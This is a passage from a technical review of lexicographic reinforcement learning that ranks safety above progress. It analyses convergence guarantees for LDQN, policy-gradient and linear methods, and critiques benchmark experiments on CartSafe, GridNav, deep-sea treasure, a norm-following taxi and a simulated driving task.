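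The table proof avoids this difficulty by covering only the updates after the filters have stopped making mistakes. A network whose error never falls below some $e$ may keep making mistakes near the edge of the tolerance. In the obstacle example with a tolerance of 0.05, the filter should drop swerving at 25 metres. The difference in safety changes by 0.01 per metre, so a safety error of 0.005 moves that cutoff by half a metre. If swerving is worth 4 on progress and braking 1, every target for arriving in that half metre is wrong by $0.9\times3=2.7$. The shared weights then spread the error to states outside that half metre.

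Even a filter with no errors gives the progress network a difficult function to learn. The best available progress value drops from 4 to 1 as the distance passes 25 metres, but a standard network's outputs vary continuously with its inputs. The network therefore replaces the drop with a slope, which makes some values near 25 metres too high or too low.

Randomness in the environment reduces the damage, because the average target depends on all the states the car might reach. If the car has a 2% chance of landing where the filter is wrong, an error of 2.7 there changes the average target by 0.054. Learning might therefore be stable if the agent seldom arrives near an edge. Proving this would require a bound on how often that happens while the policy keeps changing.

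We can avoid the moving targets by training the safety network first and then freezing it. Suppose its estimates are all within $e_1$ of the truth and $\tau\ge2e_1$. The filter then keeps every action that is truly best on safety, however small the gaps. As in the argument for Proposition 1, the total loss on safety is at most

$$\frac{\tau+2e_1}{1-\gamma_1}$$

Learning the progress values is now an ordinary problem with a fixed set of allowed actions in each state. These sets contain every action that a lexicographically optimal policy would take, if such a policy exists. If the progress estimates are within $e_2$ of the optimal values in this problem and the agent always takes the allowed action with the highest estimate, its progress falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most $2e_2/(1-\gamma_2)$.

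This calculation doesn't require a finite number of states or any gaps, but it covers only two objectives. It also needs very accurate values. With $e_1=0.02$, $\tau=0.04$ and $\gamma_1=0.99$, the limit on the safety loss is 8, which is useless if safety values lie between −1 and 0. To bring the limit below 1, $e_1$ must be below 0.0025.

### What theory says about deep Q-networks

Deep Q-networks as trained in practice have no such guaranteed error bound. The closest result covers a simplified version with a single reward. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) divides training into rounds. In each round, a new network is fitted to targets computed from the previous one, as if the algorithm updated the target network only after the fit was complete. One part of the resulting error shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds, and the other depends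 on the amount of data and how well the networks can represent the targets.

Their result assumes that training finds the best-fitting network in each round, that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution covering the relevant states, and that the expected targets are smooth enough for a network to approximate. In practice, gradient descent may fail to find the best fit, and the contents of the replay buffer depend on the agent's earlier choices.

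The restricted rule uses the same target for objective 1 as an ordinary deep Q-network, so the result would apply to that objective in LDQN under the same assumptions. The result still wouldn't guarantee a correct filter, because it bounds only the average error over states. An average error of 0.01 could come from an error of 0.5 in 2% of states, and those states may well include near-collisions.

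For objective 2, the smoothness assumption is doubtful too, because the best available progress value jumps wherever the kept set changes. Averaging can make the expected target smooth again if the next state is sufficiently random, but the jump remains if the motion is predictable.

### The theorem for policy gradients

Skalse and colleagues do prove a convergence result that covers some neural networks, but for different algorithms, which they call policy-based lexicographic reinforcement learning (PB-LRL). A network with weights $\theta$ outputs the probability of each action, and training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected reward directly. There is no filter on actions. With two objectives, the method first raises $J_1$ to the highest level it can reach, $k_1$, and then solves

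$$\text{maximise } J_2(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_1(\theta)\ge k_1-\tau$$

The method weights safety, $J_1$, by a Lagrange multiplier $\mu_1\ge0$ that changes during training. The policy follows the gradient of $J_2+\mu_1J_1$. The multiplier rises while safety is below the limit and falls while safety is above it. If the limit is −0.10 and the current policy's safety is −0.15, the multiplier rises by 0.05 times its learning rate.

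All these updates run at the same time but at different speeds. The critics, which estimate the current policy's values, update fastest, followed by the policy's steps for objective 1, the multiplier's updates, and the policy's steps for objective 2. The ratio of each learning rate to the next faster one must tend to zero, as it does with rates of $t^{-0.6}$, $t^{-0.7}$, $t^{-0.8}$ and $t^{-0.9}$. In the limit, each process behaves as if the faster ones had finished and the slower ones were fixed. Objective 1 therefore settles before objective 2, and no one needs to know when it has settled. However, the rates separate slowly. After a million steps with these rates, objective 2's learning rate is still about a sixteenth of objective 1's.

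By Theorem 3, if the method finds a local or global optimum with one reward, up to some error, it finds a local or global lexicographic optimum with several, up to errors $\epsilon_i$. The theorem requires bounded rewards, the same kind of training objective for every reward, a policy that is twice differentiable in its weights, and critics that converge when the policy is held fixed. It doesn't require the tolerance to be smaller than an action gap. The constraint applies to the policy's expected reward as a whole, so a small error in the safety estimate shifts the limit slightly and doesn't rule out any action entirely.

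The errors $\epsilon_i$ depend on how well the networks can represent values and policies, and they can be large. For objective 2, one part is

$$\epsilon_\theta\left(\max R_2+\mu\,\frac{\max R_1}{1-\gamma_1}\right)$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ measures how far the network's policies are from an arbitrary policy, and $\mu$ is the size of the multiplier. If rewards are at most 1, $\gamma_1=0.99$, $\mu=5$ and $\epsilon_\theta=0.01$, this part is about 5.

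One step in the proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't hold as stated. They argue that if gradient ascent finds the optimum of each objective, it also finds the optimum of their weighted sum, but this isn't true of functions in general. On the interval from 0 to 10, gradient ascent maximises both $2x$ and $\sin x-2.1x$ from any starting point, because the first always increases and the second always decreases. Their sum, $\sin x-0.1x$, has a peak of height 0.85 near $x=1.5$ and another of height 0.22 near $x=7.8$, so gradient ascent can get stuck on the lower one.

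The theorem still holds despite this objection if all the discount factors are equal. In that case, $J_2+\mu_1J_1$ is the expected return for the single reward $R_2+\mu_1R_1$, so a method that finds the optimum for every bounded reward also finds it for this one. If the discount factors differ, the sum doesn't correspond to a single reward in this way, and the proof would need another argument.

Two corollaries apply the theorem to particular methods. Corollary 1 covers lexicographic A2C, a version of a standard actor-critic algorithm, with critics that are linear in fixed, independent features. The corollary relies on Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's result. The state and action sets must be finite, and the agent must be able to reach every state from every other under every policy. The corollary guarantees only a local optimum, which may be a dangerous policy that no small adjustment makes safer.

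Corollary 2 guarantees a global optimum for lexicographic PPO, which penalizes changing the policy too much in one update. The states may be continuous if they form a closed and bounded set. The policy and the critics must be networks with one hidden layer and random starting weights, and the critics must be able to represent the true values of every policy exactly. Training must use fresh samples from the states that the current policy visits, and these samples must not cluster too closely around any plane through the origin. The remaining errors vanish only as the networks become infinitely wide. The slowest-shrinking part of the error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the width, so halving it takes sixteen times as many neurons.

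The corollary also requires the penalty coefficient $\kappa$ to be greater than 1, but this doesn't seem to be enough. If $\kappa$ is constant, the bound in the proof keeps a term proportional to $1/\kappa$ no matter how long training lasts or how wide the networks are. That term would vanish if $\kappa$ grew during training, for instance like $\sqrt n$ at the $n$th policy update.

Corollary 2 shows that a neural network can in principle learn a lexicographic optimum without depending on action gaps. It does not cover the networks in Skalse and colleagues' experiments, which had either two hidden layers or none. Neither corollary covers LDQN, which has no separate policy network or multiplier, learns from old data, and removes actions by comparing estimates.

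### Guarantees for linear models

Xue and colleagues stay closer to the value-based method that filters actions, but they replace the network with a linear model in $d$ known features of each state and action. The rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features, so the Q-values of every policy are too. The state space may be infinite, and a table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair.

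A linear model lets the agent calculate how wrong its estimates might be. At each decision, the agent compares the uncertainty of the remaining actions with a threshold. If an action is too uncertain, the agent takes it to collect data. Otherwise, it filters the actions by each objective in order, halves the threshold and checks again.

The error limit determines the filter's tolerances. If all estimates are within $e$ of the truth, objective 1 needs a tolerance of $2e$ to keep the best action, which is the lower end of the band derived above. An action that passes can be worse than the best one by up to $4e$. Since $\lambda$ is the most that an action can gain on an objective per unit that it loses on a higher one, a passing action can beat the optimal one on objective 2 by up to $4\lambda e$. Estimation errors can add $2e$, so objective 2 needs a tolerance of $(2+4\lambda)e$. By the same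 reasoning, objective 3 needs $(2+4\lambda+4\lambda^2)e$. For $\lambda=4$, these tolerances are $2e$, $18e$ and $82e$.

These tolerances can't shrink faster than the errors, as they could under a fixed schedule. They also don't have to stay below the action gaps. The filter may keep a slightly worse action for a while, and the regret bound includes the resulting loss.

The learning target, however, uses the value of the action the agent took next, as SARSA does. The learned values therefore reflect the agent's later mistakes, which could make the optimal action look bad. Xue and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the optimal action stays lexicographically best even when future rewards carry different weights, as long as all objectives share these weights. This assumption seems to exclude many tasks in which an action is good only if the right actions follow.

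The assumption that $\lambda$ is finite fails in much the same places as condition 5. In the obstacle example, if swerving gains 3 on progress compared with braking and lowers the safety value by 0.01 at 21 metres, $\lambda$ must be at least 300 there. At 20.1 metres it must be at least 3,000, and it grows without limit as the distance approaches 20. If the values are continuous, $\lambda$ can be finite only if the gain in progress also disappears where the safety values cross. The regret bound depends on $\lambda$ instead of the smallest action gap, but $\lambda$ is also unknown, and small gaps can make it infinite.

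Research on bandits, in which the agent repeatedly faces the same choice, suggests that the dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) showed that regret over $T$ rounds can be kept to about $T^{2/3}$ without prior information, and left open whether $\sqrt T$ is possible. At $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. *Multiple Trade-offs* (Xue, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reached about $d\sqrt T$ for bandits with linear rewards. *Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied infinitely many options whose rewards vary smoothly. When an upper limit on $\lambda$ is known, the regret on objective 3 again has the factor $1+\lambda+\lambda^2$. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $\lambda$ in general. For two objectives, it removes the need to know $\lambda$,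 but the regret then grows faster with $T$.

A finite, known $\lambda$ also removes much of the reason for ranking the objectives, because a weighted sum can then have the same optimum as the ranking. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* for a bandit with $m$ objectives, where objective $i$ has the weight $(1+\lambda)^{m-i}$. For three objectives and $\lambda=4$, the weights are 25, 5 and 1. In their experiments, the weighted-sum algorithm had less regret on objectives 2 and 3 than the one that filtered by priority, although its theoretical bound was worse.

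LDQN falls outside all these results because a network learns its features during training, while a linear model has fixed features known in advance. Xue and colleagues' reinforcement-learning paper does consider a model that is only approximately linear, with errors of up to $\varepsilon$ in the rewards and transition probabilities. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average loss per episode on objective 1 is at most

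$$\frac{dH^2}{\sqrt K}+\varepsilon\,dH^2$$

after $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. With 20 features and 50 steps, the first term takes a million episodes to fall to 50, which is the most that an agent can earn in an episode when rewards are at most 1. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ the second term is also 50, and it never shrinks. For objective 3 and $\lambda=4$, both terms are 21 times as large.

The 2026 bandit experiments give a small example of how using the wrong model can hurt performance. Three of the ten options tied on objective 1, two of those also tied on objective 2, and objective 3 decided between them. The rewards followed an S-shaped curve, but the linear method from *Multiple Trade-offs* assumed a straight line. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret stayed fairly small on objective 1 but grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds on objectives 2 and 3. The weighted-sum and filtering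 algorithms, which used the right curve and learned all three objectives, did much better on objectives 2 and 3. They also had fewer effective parameters to learn, so the wrong curve may not explain the whole difference.

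## Benchmark experiments against constrained reinforcement learning

No theorem covers LDQN, so the evidence for it is experimental. Experiments can't confirm convergence directly, because convergence concerns what happens as training continues indefinitely. They can show whether an agent has found the lexicographically optimal policy by the time training stops, but only on tasks where we know that policy. On other tasks, the usual evidence is a learning curve that levels off, but the curve can do so at the wrong policy, as it would for the SARSA agent that learned to stop too soon.

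### Learning time with more rewards

Skalse and colleagues first measured how learning time grows with the number of rewards. For each trial, they generated 30 random decision processes with 256 or 512 states, four actions and noisy rewards, and counted the episodes until the average reward per episode stabilized. They tested three tabular algorithms (the restricted rule, Expected SARSA and lexicographic double Q-learning), with a tolerance of 1% of the best value, as well as lexicographic A2C and PPO. Learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that the algorithms can handle many objectives.

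This may have a less encouraging explanation. Two actions in a random process seldom have almost the same value, so the first few filters may often leave only one of the four actions. Further rewards then add little time because they don't affect the choice. Learning could slow down much more on tasks with many ties, which are the tasks that need a ranking.

These processes are also small enough to solve exactly, and whoever generates them knows the transition probabilities. The same runs could therefore have tested the convergence theorem by comparing each final policy with the true lexicographic optimum, but the published results give only the learning times.

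### LDQN against three constrained algorithms

The second experiment used neural networks on three tasks, each with a reward and a cost. LDQN had to minimise the cost first and maximise the reward second. Skalse and colleagues compared it with three algorithms for constrained problems:

- RCPO maximises reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit.
- AproPO looks for a policy whose average reward and average cost both lie in given ranges.
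- VaR_AC maximises reward while keeping the probability of a high cost below a limit.

They also ran lexicographic A2C and PPO, as well as an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) and ordinary A2C, which ignore the cost.

In CartSafe, the agent moves a cart with a pole attached. It receives more reward the higher the pole is and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. GridNav is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares. The agent receives more reward for reaching the goal quickly and incurs a cost for entering an unsafe square. At each step, it has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. In Intersection, the agent drives a car through dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision.

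| Setting | CartSafe | GridNav | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO: limit on expected cost | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| AproPO: reward range | 90 to 350 | 90 to 100 | 9 to 10 |
| AproPO: cost range | 0 to 10 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1 |
| VaR_AC: cost to stay under with 95% probability | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| LDQN: tolerance as a share of the best value | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Hidden layers in the networks | two of 24 units | none | two of 512 units |

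LDQN took random actions 5% of the time and kept 100,000 experiences in its replay buffer. Each algorithm ran ten times on each task. Ten runs are enough to reveal large differences but not to establish reliability, because even if all ten succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

The table shows that the algorithms were solving different problems. In CartSafe, a policy with an expected cost of 9 is optimal for RCPO if no other policy within the cost limit earns more reward, but it fails LDQN's objective if a cost of zero is achievable. When LDQN has a lower cost than RCPO, or RCPO a higher reward than LDQN, both algorithms may be working as intended. Skalse and colleagues accept that the policies differ in kind but consider them similar enough to compare.

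In CartSafe, every constrained or lexicographic algorithm learned a fairly safe policy except VaR_AC, which struggled. Of the safer algorithms, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as DQN and A2C. RCPO and AproPO earned the next most, followed by the lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO, which reduced the cost further.

This is LDQN's best result, but it isn't evidence of convergence. Plots of the final policies show that LDQN's cart sometimes left the safe region, and Skalse and colleagues note that the task allows high reward without leaving it. A lexicographically optimal policy would therefore have no cost. The tolerance probably isn't why LDQN fell short, since even a learned cost of 5 would give a tolerance of only 0.005. Errors in the learned costs or too little training seem more likely causes.

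In Intersection, every algorithm had about the same cost as an agent that acts at random. Rewards still increased during training. Among the constrained algorithms, lexicographic A2C and RCPO earned the most, roughly as much as DQN and A2C. RCPO's cost limit may not have restricted it at all, because if an episode ends at the first collision, the cost can never exceed 1 and every policy meets the limit.

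Skalse and colleagues say that the lexicographic algorithms "fail gracefully" because they improve the second objective when the first is too difficult. This would happen in LDQN if the cost network gave all actions nearly the same value, since all of them would then pass the filter and the reward network would determine the choice. Whether that is graceful depends on the task. A car that reaches its destination more often but collides as often as a random driver is not safe, and a designer who ranked safety first might prefer that it not drive at all.

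### Why LDQN stayed at the start in GridNav

LDQN was the safest algorithm in GridNav, but it earned no reward, and the plots show it mostly staying near the start square. Lexicographic A2C and PPO earned the most and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC. VaR_AC earned a fairly high reward and RCPO a low one, while AproPO did badly on both reward and safety.

LDQN's proportional tolerance could explain this, though nobody has tested it. The tolerance is 5% of the best expected cost, so it is close to zero wherever the agent can stay away from unsafe squares. Suppose the only route to the goal passes beside one unsafe square. If all four random directions are equally likely, the chance of slipping into it is $0.1/4=0.025$, so one step beside it has an expected cost of about 0.025. If the best alternative has an expected cost of 0.001, the tolerance is 0.00005, and the filter rejects the route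 however large the reward. A fixed tolerance of 0.05 would allow it, and RCPO's limit of 5 would allow about 200 such steps.

If every route to the goal is slightly riskier than staying put, LDQN's behaviour is also correct under a strict ranking, even though it earns nothing. The problem would then lie in ranking the objectives so strictly.

At least two other explanations are possible. One is noise in the learned costs, which can decide most choices when the tolerance is almost zero. The other is exploration. LDQN acts at random only 5% of the time, so if the cost network keeps it near the start, it may reach the goal too rarely to learn its value. A run with a fixed tolerance and a count of how often the agent reached the goal in training would help distinguish between these explanations.

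The neural network may not be responsible, because the GridNav networks had no hidden layers. If their input had one entry per square, they stored a separate number for each square and action, as a table does.

The printed settings also omit the absolute value. With costs entered as negative rewards, this would make the tolerance negative and the filter would remove every action, so the program can't have worked that way. The code presumably takes the absolute value, but the tolerance would still shrink to almost nothing when that value is near zero.

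### Varying the tolerance in CartSafe

Skalse and colleagues ran LDQN in CartSafe with tolerances from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and found that the tolerance affected performance fairly gradually. This suggests that a designer who doesn't know the action gaps can choose a moderately wrong tolerance without ruining the policy. The gradual effect makes sense for a task with continuous states, where a slightly larger tolerance allows a few more actions in a few more states.

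GridNav could behave quite differently, because a small change in the tolerance could take the agent from no reward to nearly the full reward if a single risky step separates it from the goal. The CartSafe tolerance settings were also far apart. If they are shares of the best value, the smallest one above zero is 200 times the tolerance in the main CartSafe experiment.

The setting of zero is a useful baseline because the reward network then almost never affects the choice of action, and any reward is a by-product of avoiding cost. The same could be largely true at 0.1%. LDQN's high reward in CartSafe therefore doesn't prove that the second objective influenced its actions. To find out, we would need to know how often each objective determined the action.

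### Limits on time outside a region

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa report these counts for their lexicographic deep Q-network, which uses fixed thresholds. They tested it on a cart-pole task in which the controller chooses among five forces between −10 and 10 newtons. The first constraint is to keep the pole within 0.03 radians of vertical, the second is to keep the cart within 0.1 metres of the centre, and the remaining objective is to use little force. The designer allowed the system to be outside each range either 5% or 15% of the time.

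Each objective had its own network, trained independently of the others for about 400 episodes. The controller combines the networks only when it acts. It removes the actions whose learned angle cost is above the threshold, does the same for position, and takes the action with the lowest force cost from those that remain. If no remaining action meets a threshold, it minimises that cost instead. Switching from 5% to 15% therefore requires no new training.

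These are the results over 100 test episodes:

| Controller | Time outside position range | Time outside angle range | Average force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force network only | 73.8% | 22.3% | 0.29 N |
| Angle network only | 48.1% | 0.7% | 0.39 N |
| Position network only | 0.2% | 15.6% | 2.97 N |
| Lexicographic, 5% allowed | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.39 N |
| Lexicographic, 15% allowed | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.17 N |
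| Weighted sum | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.54 N |

The paper's text and table differ in two places. The text gives 72.8% and 12.3% for the force network, and it swaps the two percentages for the 15% controller. Both lexicographic controllers stay within their limits under either set of figures.

The 5% controller used 45% less force than the weighted sum and was slightly better on both constraints. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa chose the weights (1 for force, 5 for angle and 25 for position) by grid search and say that finer tuning could improve the result. The clearer advantage is that the same three networks worked for both limits, while the weighted sum would need retraining for the 15% limit.

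It is harder to explain why, with 5% allowed, the position network made 85% of the decisions, the force network 11% and the angle network 4%. The paper sets the threshold by dividing the allowed share by $1-\gamma$, which gives $0.05/0.005=10$ for $\gamma=0.995$. But the position network, acting alone, left the cart out of range only 0.2% of the time, a discounted cost of about $0.002/0.005=0.4$. Accurate position values would therefore be far below the threshold in most states, and the force network should have made nearly all the decisions. Either the position network greatly overestimated the cost, or the program used a stricter threshold than the paper gives.

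Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's convergence guarantee assumes that the networks represent the values exactly. Their controller stayed within its limits by a wide margin, but overestimating the cost would also produce a wide margin. Good performance on the constraints is therefore weak evidence that the values converged.

The thresholds in the experiments limit an average, although the problem is called chance-constrained. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, define a chance constraint as a limit on the probability that the total cost of an episode exceeds some amount. VaR_AC uses this kind of constraint. The difference matters when failures are rare but severe. A cart that is out of range for all of one episode in twenty, and in range for all of the others, is out of range 5% of the time on average. It meets a 5% limit on the average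 but violates a requirement that 99% of episodes stay mostly in range.

Lu and Yi handle such constraints by tracking how much of the allowed cost remains during a run. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's controller compares future cost with the same threshold in every state, regardless of the cost already incurred. It could therefore use up the full allowance more than once in a run, although it didn't in these tests.

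### Deep-sea treasure

Deep-sea treasure comes much closer to testing convergence, because the right answers are known in advance. A submarine moves on an 11 by 10 grid containing ten treasures, with larger treasures farther away. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so there are ten sensible policies, one for each treasure. The episode ends when the submarine reaches a treasure or after 50 steps. Given a threshold on treasure size, the submarine should go to the nearest treasure larger than the threshold.

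Dornheim used this task to test gTLO, the network that takes the thresholds as inputs. Its only view of the grid was a greyscale picture of 84 by 84 pixels. The comparisons were a weighted sum, an older deep method called dTLQ that trains a separate network for each threshold, and a version of gTLO that also trained separate networks. These are the averages over ten runs of 250,000 steps:

| Method | Share of the ten solutions found | Share of its solutions that were right |
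|---|---|---|
| gTLO | 98% | 99% |
| gTLO with separate networks | 98% | 98% |
| dTLQ | 66% | 96% |
| Weighted sum | 20% | 100% |

The weighted sum found only the nearest and the farthest treasure, because no choice of weights makes any of the other eight best. gTLO found all ten in most runs. This is good evidence that a network trained with the restricted rule can reach the right policies, at least with two objectives in a deterministic environment.

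The task is also easy for the filter. There is no discounting and the submarine can turn back, so it can still reach the largest treasure after any move except one that ends the episode at a smaller treasure. The first objective only has to rule out those moves, and the second then finds the shortest route to a treasure that is still allowed. Most treasures differ enough in value for the filter to tolerate large errors.

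gTLO's rare failures fit this account. The two solutions it sometimes missed, each in one run out of ten, were the treasures worth 2 and 3. Dornheim drew the training thresholds from 100 evenly spaced values between 0.5 and 100, and only one of these, at about 2.5, selects the treasure worth 3. An error of half a unit in the learned value of either treasure is enough to lose it. The failures thus occurred where the margin for error was smallest, although two cases are too few to confirm the cause.

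gTLO first found the full set of solutions after 61,000 steps on average, compared with about 141,600 for separate networks. Dornheim attributes this to sharing knowledge between thresholds. But the version with separate networks also used the independent learning rule instead of the restricted one, so the comparison changes two things at once. It does show that the independent rule can work well when each network serves a single threshold.

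Dornheim's second task was a simulated press that forms a metal cup in five steps, with friction that varies from one cup to the next. The two objectives were even wall thickness and low material use. Separate networks did better at first, but gTLO was ahead after about 1,250 episodes, and both clearly beat the weighted sum. The agent doesn't know the friction when it makes its first decision, so it can't achieve the best result at every friction level. The experiment therefore ranks the methods but doesn't test whether any reached an optimum.

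Both tasks satisfy a restriction that safety problems often violate. gTLO requires the reward with a threshold to be zero until the last step of the episode, because Q-values count only future rewards. If an agent needs a total of 10 and has already earned 6, an action worth another 4 is enough, but its Q-value of 4 is below the threshold of 10. Collisions and time in a danger zone also accumulate during the episode, so they cause the same problem. A tolerance measured from the best action avoids it, because past rewards are the same for every available action.

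### A taxi that follows norms

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from March 2026, applies the same kind of filter to social and legal norms. Its agent is a taxi on a 10 by 10 grid that chooses a direction and a speed at each step. The norms forbid speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. A separate program decides whether an exception applies, for instance when the taxi is late. Objective 1 is to avoid violations, each worth −1, and objective 2 is to deliver a passenger quickly. The agent appears to use ordinary tabular Q-learning, and it trained for 2,000,000 steps in the first two versions of the task.

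The best possible reward without a violation is also known for this task. In the first version it is 79, and the agent earned 77 without violating a norm. It lost two points because its state included only a rough measure of time, so it couldn't tell exactly when one part of the day would end and the norms would change. The second version added a reward for picking up the passenger and removed the penalty for waiting before the pickup. There the agent earned the optimal 140.5, again without a violation.

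One of the two agents tested had zero tolerance, which earlier sections described as a poor choice for learned values. It probably worked because compliant actions can tie exactly. If the table starts at zero and the agent can always avoid all violations, every target for a compliant action is $0+\gamma\times0=0$ and its entry stays at zero, so actions that are truly tied remain tied throughout training. The result doesn't carry over to LDQN, because a neural network would lose these ties at once.

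The second version also shows that an agent can reach the optimum and still behave in a way the designer didn't intend. The taxi waited until evening to collect its passenger because the exception for lateness then allowed it to speed. It broke no norm, and better learning would not have changed its behaviour, since the rewards made waiting the best choice.

Another version tested the tolerance by adding a shortcut across pavement. The agent with zero tolerance took the longer route, while the agent with a tolerance of 1 crossed the pavement, earning more reward but committing one violation. The thesis describes this setting as tolerating one violation, but on a map with several worthwhile shortcuts, the same agent could commit a violation at each one.

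The thesis also proposes setting the tolerance as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst actions in the current state, so that it doesn't depend on where zero lies. If the costs are 0, 0.2 and 1, 10% gives a tolerance of 0.1, whereas a percentage of the best value would give zero. This wouldn't necessarily help in GridNav. Any percentage below 100% excludes the worst action whenever the actions differ, so the agent still won't step towards the goal if that is the riskiest action available.

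## Driving simulations with safety ranked first

Driving experiments count a learner's crashes and broken rules rather than checking whether it has found the lexicographically optimal policy, which nobody knows for a car in traffic. The main example is Li and Czarnecki's experiment with a simulated car. Li's 2019 master's thesis, *Autonomous Driving*, describes the same experiment and also analyzes what the tolerance filter can achieve.

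### The task and its rewards

The car drives in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on two roads that cross. Traffic on the minor road must give way to traffic on the major road, and cars must turn from the correct lane. In each episode the car gets a random route through random traffic. The episode ends when the car crashes, leaves the scene or runs out of time. SUMO controls the other cars with a model that imitates human drivers. The simulator treats vehicles as point masses that change lanes instantly. The agent chooses among nine actions for speed and lane, and the steering follows the route.

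The agent's input covers the nearest surrounding vehicles, up to 32. For each vehicle, it includes the speed, position, heading, signals and time to collision, along with one of seven relations to the agent's car, such as "ahead", "merging into the same lane" or "on a crossing route". These relations describe how the lanes connect but not the shape of the road.

| Priority | Objective | Form | Reward or rule |
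|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid lane changes | Hand-written rule | Removes changes into a missing lane or inside the intersection |
| 2 | Safety | Learned | −1 for a collision, or if the time to collision with any vehicle is below 3 seconds and falling |
| 3 | Traffic rules | Learned | −1 for failing to yield, −0.02 for failing to proceed with right of way, up to −1 for being in the wrong lane |
| 4 | Comfort and speed | Hand-written rule | Prefers accelerating up to the speed limit; avoids lane changes and extreme actions |

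Both learned objectives had a tolerance of 0.2 during training. Li and Czarnecki don't report the hand-tuned safety tolerance they used in the test.

The safety reward is more complicated than the −1 per collision in earlier examples, because a step spent closing in on another car also gets −1. This is presumably because near misses give the network more to learn from than crashes alone. A safety value is therefore no longer roughly minus the probability of crashing. The reward could even favor a crash, because a crash ends the episode. With $\gamma=0.9$, crashing now gives a return of $-1$, while closing in for three steps and then escaping gives $-(1+0.9+0.81)=-2.71$. This may be rarer in practice than the formula suggests, because Li and Czarnecki call their description simplified, and the program sets the near-miss penalty to zero in some situations where its estimate of the time to collision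 is unreliable.

The tolerance of 0.2 also weakens the traffic-rule reward. If a car with right of way waits one more step before moving off, it loses only about 0.02, so waiting and going both pass the filter. The learned penalty for hesitating therefore has no effect here, and the car moves because the hand-written rule for speed selects acceleration.

### A safety value for each vehicle

Li and Czarnecki trained two versions of the ranked agent. In TLDQN, the safety network processes each surrounding vehicle with the same layers, adds up the results, and passes the sum through further layers to get one value per action. Because the results are summed, the order in which the vehicles are listed doesn't affect the output.

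TLfDQN learns a separate safety value for each vehicle and takes the lowest:

$$Q_{\text{safety}}(s,a)=\min_i\,Q\big((s_e,s_i),a\big)$$

Here $s_e$ is the state of the agent's own car and $s_i$ is the state of vehicle $i$. Suppose three vehicles are nearby:

| Action | Car ahead | Car behind | Car in next lane | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.02 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Accelerate | −0.40 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.40 |
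| Change lane | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, an action needs a safety value of at least −0.30. Braking and changing lane both meet this threshold, so the agent uses the traffic-rule network to choose between them.

Each vehicle has its own reward $r_i$, which is −1 if the agent's car hits that vehicle or closes in on it. The learning target is

$$r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q\big((s'_e,s'_i),a'\big)$$

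One moment of driving can therefore provide 32 training targets instead of one. The targets also identify the vehicle that caused a penalty, whereas TLDQN has to learn this from many different scenes.

The minimum can be too optimistic, though. Each target assumes that the car's next action will be the best one for avoiding that vehicle. Suppose the car ahead is about to brake hard and a truck is close behind. Braking avoids the car ahead, accelerating avoids the truck, and no action avoids both. Both vehicles' values are close to 0, and so is their minimum, although a crash is almost certain.

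This holds more generally because, whatever the car does, its total penalty is at least as large as the penalty from any one vehicle. The true safety value is therefore at most the minimum of the true per-vehicle values. The independent learning rule has a similar flaw, since it calculates the value of progress as if the safety filter didn't exist.

Li and Czarnecki originally proposed giving the per-vehicle values as extra inputs to a network that also receives the whole scene. That network could have reduced this error by learning to recognise when the car is boxed in. The version they tested omits it and uses only the minimum of the per-vehicle values.

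### Violation rates

Li and Czarnecki compared both agents with an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) that learned from a weighted sum of the rewards. They tested the agents on 1,000 random episodes and also tried TLfDQN on a ring road that it had never seen in training:

| Violation | DQN, single weighted reward | TLDQN | TLfDQN | TLfDQN on the ring road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 32.9% | 10.9% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
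| Yielding violations | 8.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Turning violations | 16.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% | not applicable |

A collision rate of 3.6% is low only by comparison. Each episode is one short trip on these roads, and a car that made 20 such trips a day, each with an independent 3.6% risk, would have about a 52% chance of crashing each day.

The rates also affect one another. A car that crashes before the intersection can't turn from the wrong lane, so frequent crashes reduce the number of turning violations. Assuming no episode contains both a crash and a turning violation, turning violations occurred in about 24% of the DQN's crash-free episodes, 8.5% of TLDQN's and 2.5% of TLfDQN's. Failures to yield often precede crashes, so the traffic-rule network can prevent collisions even though it ranks below safety, especially because it has right-of-way information that the safety network lacks.

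TLDQN and TLfDQN have the same kind of traffic-rule network, and they failed to yield about equally often, in 9 and 10 episodes respectively. But TLfDQN made far fewer turning violations, possibly because TLDQN's less accurate safety network wrongly ruled out lane changes that the car needed to turn. Some turning violations may have been unavoidable, since the road was sometimes too crowded for a lane change.

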